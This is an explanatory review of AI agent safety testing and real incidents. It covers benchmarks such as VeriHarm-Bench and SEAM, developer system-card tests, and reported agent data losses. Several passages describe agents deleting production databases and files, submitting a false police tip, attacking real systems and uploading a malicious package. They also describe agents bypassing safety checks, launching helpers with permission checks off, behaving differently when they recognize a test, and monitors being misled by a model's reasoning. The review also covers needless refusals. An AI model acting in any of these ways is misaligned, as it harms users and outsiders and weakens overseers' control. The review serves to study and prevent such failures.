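*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong et al., 2024) presented ToolEmu, an early environment for testing risky tool use by language models. ToolEmu uses a language model to simulate the tools, generating a plausible result from the tool's description and the agent's call. A tester can therefore study how an agent handles a bank transfer without building a working banking tool. Another model scores the finished transcript for safety and helpfulness.

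The ToolEmu benchmark had 144 test cases using 36 sets of tools. The safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases, as scored by a model. Human reviewers concluded that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified could really have happened.

More recent benchmarks often run agents on a working computer and then inspect the state they leave it in. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) study what they call *harmful success*, in which an agent completes a harmless request but also causes damage. In their example, a user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can be run repeatedly without adding the same lines twice. The agent prevents duplicates by emptying the source file.

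Chen and colleagues built the benchmark from 200 ordinary shell-scripting tasks, which already had tests for whether the work was correct:

1. An agent completed the original task.
2. Another model changed the request slightly, either by making it less specific or by giving the agent more discretion. It also wrote a program to detect a particular kind of harm.
3. The agent tried the new version without seeing either test. If it did the work correctly and caused the harm, the task became a candidate. Otherwise, the other model could revise the request and the harm test, for up to five attempts in total.
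4. Two models scored the 1,046 candidates for quality, and Chen and colleagues kept the best 150.

They then tested four stronger models that had played no part in building the benchmark. Programs did all the scoring.

| Model | Task completed | Completed with the harm | Completed without it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
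| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

Each harm rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the differences between the last three models could be due to chance, but Opus 4.8 did clearly worse.

Chen and colleagues selected tasks that had already led a weaker model to cause harm, so these rates don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. The first rewording led to harm in only 16% to 21% of attempts, depending on which model wrote it. The results are still worrying, because all four models would have looked reliable if scored only on task completion.

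Some of the tasks are probably flawed. Three people reviewed a sample of 25, and a majority of them judged 21 valid. At that rate, about 24 of the benchmark's 150 tasks are flawed. Even if every flawed task had been wrongly counted as harmful, the average harm rate on the valid ones would still be about 50%. On the other hand, each program checks for only one kind of harm, so the benchmark misses any other damage.

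Inspecting the final state also misses temporary harm. For example, an agent could make a private folder public for ten minutes and then restore the setting. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) therefore recommends recording the agent's steps as well, so testers can check for deletions, permission changes, access to passwords and false claims that the work is finished.

Other benchmarks differ in where the danger comes from:

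- In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, the instructions for managing live systems are incomplete. Hand-written checks determine whether the agent did the job and whether it went too far.
- ClashBench, which Chen and colleagues describe, measures whether an agent disrupts a job that is already running in order to complete its own.
- Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, use harmless instructions on a simulated desktop. The danger may already be there, such as a link to a phishing site, or the agent may create it by forwarding a document that contains passwords.
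- In *SEAM* (2026), the agent can recognize a hazard, such as an allergy, only by combining two harmless-looking facts.

*SEAM* also measures how often agents complete a harmless twin of each task, which is a good way to detect needless refusals. For the storage agent, a tester could prepare two volumes with the same size, age and tags, and mention only one of them in the instructions for the monthly payroll. A good agent would keep the payroll volume and clear the other. An agent that left both alone would avoid losing the payroll data but fail the harmless task.

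*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) is much larger, with about 7,400 automatically scored cases drawn from real code repositories. Giving agents guidelines and purpose-built tools reduced average misbehavior by up to 52%. The benchmark also measures how well agents do their work, which didn't get worse, so the improvement can't simply come from agents doing less.

*OSGuard* (2026) tests the models that guard an agent, first on single actions and then while the agent works. An operator should test an approval gate both ways, because a list of sample commands can't show how the agent will respond when the gate blocks an action.

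Realistic tests can cause real damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged that this and similar cases had minimal impact, but it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Anyone testing the storage agent should likewise use a separate account with invented data and make sure the agent can't reach the real account.

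### Developers' own tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's abilities and risks, includes two tests of destructive actions. According to *Claude Code*, an outside summary of the card, one test uses "resampling" on real transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding agent. In resampling, the tester cuts a recorded session at a chosen point and has the model continue from there. The situation is realistic, and the tester can repeat the decisive step many times. But if another model produced the earlier steps, the model under test might never have reached that point on its own.

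Developers usually report progress by comparing a model with earlier ones. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8 took far fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and also refused fewer harmless requests. Yet in Chen and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.8 caused the harm in 72% of tasks. A model can improve on its predecessor and still be unreliable on tasks chosen to expose a weakness, so an operator needs to know how often it fails on work like their own.

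*Claude Fable 5*, a text copy of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's September announcement, reports that Opus 5.5 was much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse in an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic also expanded its tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents.

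In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a large improvement on a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs. With 100 runs, for example, GPT-6 Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3%. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes separate tests in browsers and office software, where the newer model was also significantly less likely to lose data or make unauthorized transactions.

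Developers also measure needless refusals, but often by asking the model questions in conversation. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models. That result doesn't show whether the model would clear an unneeded storage volume, because a model can answer every harmless question and still be too cautious with tools.

A low refusal rate can also be a warning sign. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, the model helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often, according to its *System Card* (2026).

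### What can make the results misleading

A language model that simulates a tool may accept a recovery command that the real service would reject. Suppose an agent deletes an AWS volume that no retention rule covers and then tries to restore it. AWS can't recover the data, but the simulated tool might reply that the volume is available again, so the agent would appear to have fixed its mistake. A tester can prevent this by keeping a fixed record of which data still exists and which commands can restore it, or by using the real service in a test account.

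**Unreliable judges.** When failures are rare, even a judge that seldom makes mistakes can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent fails in 50 of 10,000 runs, and a model that judges the transcripts catches 90% of the failures but also flags 1% of the good runs. It will flag 45 real failures and about 100 good runs. A person can review the flagged runs, but this won't find the failures the judge missed. If the judge catches a share s of all failures, a test with no flags gives an upper bound of about

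3/(s × n)

If a judge catches two-thirds of failures, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 200 takes 900 runs instead of 600. The tester can estimate the share of failures the judge catches by planting known failures among the transcripts.

Programs that check files avoid this problem during the test, but they still have to be written correctly. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, models wrote the harm tests, and human reviewers agreed only moderately about which tasks were valid, partly because it is often unclear what a reasonable user would expect the agent to leave alone.

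**Tasks with no safe solution.** If an agent can free enough space only by deleting live data, it can't complete the task without causing harm. Counting its refusal as a failure would reward the wrong behavior. The rubric in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a useful check for whether the instruction has a plausible safe interpretation. A stricter check is to have a person or another agent complete the task safely before adding it to the test.

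Impossible tasks are still worth including if the tester scores them separately. The right response is to stop and explain why the task can't be done, so an agent that claims to have finished should fail the test even if it damaged nothing.

A developer who trains an agent on this test and rewards it only for avoiding losses will teach it to leave every volume alone. Rewarding completed work as well helps, but the mix of volumes also matters. If half the volumes in training are live, asking the owner has the highest expected value, so the agent will learn to ask about every volume instead of archiving.

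A test with many live volumes is therefore good for finding failures but bad for training, unless the developer corrects for the extra live volumes. For example, the developer can restore the original proportions by multiplying the reward from each live volume by 0.01 and the reward from each unneeded one by 1.99.

The 3/n rule accounts only for chance. If a model is careful because it has recognized a test, even 30,000 clean runs are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal activity also appeared to differ between most tests and real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behavior, but testers can't assume the same of other models.

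Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't can reveal some of the effect of recognizing a test, but it misses cases in which the model recognizes the test without mentioning it. Evidence from real use is harder to dismiss. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model worked around safety checks or started helper agents with permission checks switched off. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

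That figure is reassuring, but it counts responses rather than tasks. If an agent produces 100 responses per task and each problem occurs in a different task, a rate of 0.01% per response affects 1% of tasks. In most responses, the agent also has no opportunity to do anything irreversible. For the storage agent, a more useful figure would be the share of real deletions that went ahead without a usable copy or the owner's approval.

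## Checking the safeguards against real data losses

Prepared tests can leave out the circumstances that lead an agent to destroy something valuable, so an operator should also check the safeguards against losses that people have reported. These reports vary in reliability. Most rely on one party's account, and one of the best-known cases of 2026 probably didn't involve an AI agent.

### The PocketOS database

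PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane, the company's founder, says he was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes.

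The agent found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and says he didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's programming interface (API) carried it out without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

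When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It said it hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and hadn't read Railway's documentation. It also quoted a rule against destructive commands, which Crane treats as a safeguard that failed. But the quoted rule mentions only commands for Git, the version-control system, so it didn't literally cover a call to a cloud host.

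Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's about the command and the token but not about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data, which left him with a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps backups at another site, and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane wrote his account before Railway recovered the data, which Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) says took two days.

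The recovery didn't undo all the harm. When customers arrived on Saturday to collect rental cars, the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made from the dashboard, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explains this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) announced that API deletions would also have a 48-hour delay. Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the delay would have given him ample time to cancel.

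### A production database used as scratch space

In July, a developer reworking some comparison pages connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and fix database problems by itself. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Russian for "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's Reddit post, so the details come from one person's account.

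The agent ran "prisma migrate diff", a command in the tool Prisma that compares versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma can use a "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma emptied the production database and started rebuilding it from outdated files.

The reset affected all 22 tables, including those with the site's users and reviews. Two tables disappeared completely because the outdated files didn't include them. Backups and other copies restored part of the data, and the developer had to rebuild and refill the rest. The agent noticed the damage within minutes and told the developer it was to blame. Antipov's article includes no response from Anthropic or Prisma.

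Antipov says the agent mistook the production database for a temporary one. The details also fit another explanation, that the agent may have known which database it was using but not that the Prisma command would empty it. Checking the database's name would prevent the first mistake but not the second.

### Deleted files and a television edit

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's September claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer later removed the Reddit post that made the claim, so this is the weakest evidence of the group.

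If the figures are right, the agent deleted about 470 files per second. Someone who took ten seconds to notice and stop it would have lost about 4,700 files.

In the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ, used earlier for a series of deletions, each deletion is a separate risk. But when a single command clears a folder, one mistake about the folder can affect every file in it, so an agent's good record on individual files is weak evidence that such a command is safe.

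The October case comes from a report in the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, which Gil (2026) summarizes in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before the premiere.

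*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated the loss and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. TV4 was investigating a problem with its own programme, but a named executive stands behind its account, and nobody has publicly vouched for the claim that AI deleted the series. Without better evidence, the incident should not count as a loss caused by an agent.

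The case is still useful for judging backups, because a working backup would have saved the edit no matter who deleted it. It also shows why the payoff for a loss should reflect what remains. The footage was intact, so the loss was compensable, though it required a second edit and delayed the premiere.

### A false tip to the police

Backups can't help when the irreversible action is a message. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website, one of the unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages.

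The instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that, according to Anthropic, the site gave no description of a perpetrator.

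Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the model's tip to the police in its logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable. The impact was small because the notification email went to spam, and police say nobody read the tip. If a detective had read it and questioned someone, a retraction couldn't have undone the interview.

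In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Several times, Claude submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. If that page had existed, Claude could still have backed out, so it had misjudged whether the click was reversible.

### What might have prevented each loss

The table lists the information or action each safeguard would have required. The entries are inferences from the published accounts, and those for the television edit apply to a person as much as to an agent.

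| Incident | Correct reversibility class | Doubt about the situation | Gate outside the model | Copy beyond the agent's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deletion through the API is immediate | The volume might serve production | A check or delay at Railway's API | Railway recovered the data, but only after two days |
| July database | This "diff" command empties a database | The address might be production's, or Prisma might erase it | A check of the address as well as the command | Would limit the loss to changes since the last copy |
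| September files | Deletion is final for any file without a backup | The folder might be in use | A limit on files deleted per command | Would limit the loss in the same way |
| Television edit | The edit is replaceable, but only with new work | The backup might have failed | A delay before permanent deletion | Would save the edit if someone had tested the backup |
| Police tip | Sending the form is final | A real investigator might read it | Approval before any form submission | No help |

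Railway offers tools designed for agents, but the PocketOS agent called the API directly, so confirmation prompts in those tools would have made no difference.

Limiting the token to a single project or environment might not have helped either. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered such tokens, but Crane needed his to manage domains. If those domains belonged to production, a token limited to production could still have deleted the database. Crane wanted limits by type of operation, so that a token for changing domains couldn't delete anything.

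A deletion delay is more robust because it doesn't depend on the token or the agent. Railway's automated reply in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, a support thread from August, says that nobody, including staff, can shorten the 48-hour window. But the customer thought the deletion had failed because the volume was still listed. An agent could make the same mistake and try a more destructive command, so the host should clearly show that a deletion is pending.

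Knowing the correct reversibility class wouldn't necessarily have stopped an agent that weighs harms against benefits, because such an agent can know that a deletion is permanent and still go ahead if it is sure that the data is worthless. Under Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy, the agent could never take an R4 action autonomously, however sure it was.

### When the agent is certain

Suppose the agent in the storage example is certain that the volume is a disposable test copy, so it sets the probability of live data to 0.

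| Option | Expected value | Expected regret |
|---|---:|---:|
| Delete | 10 | 0 |
| Archive, then delete | 8 | 2 |
| Ask the owner | 7 | 3 |
| Leave | 0 | 10 |

Deleting now looks like the best option, with no anticipated regret. Waiting is worth 9 whether or not the agent will learn anything, so the quasi-option value is 9 − 9 = 0. The Dixit–Pindyck value is also zero, because max(10, 9) − max(10, 0) = 0.

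The formulas work correctly, but they rely on the agent's false belief that the volume holds no live data. Every term that discourages deletion multiplies the loss by its probability, which the agent sets at 0, so raising the loss from 1,000 to a million or cubing the regret changes nothing. The agent expects 10 units from each deletion, but if 0.5% of such volumes hold live data, it gets 4.95 on average.

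An agent that is certain a deletion is safe also gains nothing by checking. Compared with deleting at once, learning whether the volume holds live data is worth 1,000p, where p is the probability that it does. At p = 0.005, that is the 5 units found earlier, but at p = 0, even a check that takes a second isn't worth making. An agent that was sure the PocketOS volume belonged only to staging would have had no reason to check.

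New evidence can't correct a probability of exactly zero. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

An agent that starts with zero odds that the data is live will stay at zero however strong the evidence is, while one that starts at one in a million can still change its mind.

Minimax regret still leads to asking despite this error, as long as the live state remains on the list. But an agent that is certain may leave that state off, and the largest regret from deletion is then 0.

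Attainable utility preservation can fail in a similar way. If the agent believes production has its own copy of the data, it expects that it could still supply the data and run the program after deleting the volume. Of the four auxiliary goals used earlier, disk space is the only one whose attainable value changes. The scaled penalty for deleting falls from 0.55 to 0.05, and the penalty for archiving falls from 0.10 to 0.025. The agent now archives only if λ is above 8, compared with 0.44 before.

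A designer can limit the damage by setting a minimum for the probability the agent assigns to a volume being needed. If the minimum is slightly above 0.2%, the point where archiving overtakes deletion, the agent will keep a copy however confident it is that the volume is unneeded. This gives up 2 units on each volume that is in fact unneeded. A tester could use the 3/n rule to justify a lower minimum, which would require the agent to identify about 1,500 volumes correctly in a row.

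Applying such a minimum to every command would be impractical, because the agent would have to consider a disaster even before listing a folder. It makes more sense to apply it only to calls that outside software has classed as irreversible. Even then, the minimum would not apply to the July command if the software treated everything called "diff" as read-only.

### How agents become certain

Anthropic has studied false certainty in more detail than the data-loss reports allow. Its September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

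In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 confused a real company with a similarly named fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the session with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which suggests that better information would have helped.

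An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 seldom considered that it might be harming outsiders. SecurityWeek reports that it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and raised the possibility of an unrelated third party in only 1%. These percentages are shares of the reasoning, not probabilities.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, after concluding that its environment was simulated. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that the model took the system date of 2026 as one sign of a simulation. When Anthropic reran the session with clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still usually went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

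A false belief therefore can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. In the storage example, suppose the agent gives no weight to the owner's loss and scores deletion at 10 even if the data is live. Raising the probability of live data from 0 to 50% then doesn't change the score. A tester can check for this fault by adding evidence that the data is live. An agent that then stops probably had a false belief, while one that admits the risk and deletes the data anyway more likely gives the loss too little weight.

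Asking the agent what it believed is a poor substitute for this test. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, the company had concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what the models said. The same caution applies to the PocketOS agent's statement that it had guessed.

Anthropic also showed the outputs from the Mythos 5 session, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. Without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. A gate could likewise show a second model the raw output but not the agent's task or reasoning.

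Withholding the agent's reasoning from the gate matters. Anthropic's newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Claude Code's auto-mode classifier, which doesn't see the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. For a storage volume, the gate could query the cloud host for the volume's environment and the machine that last used it, and ignore the agent's description.
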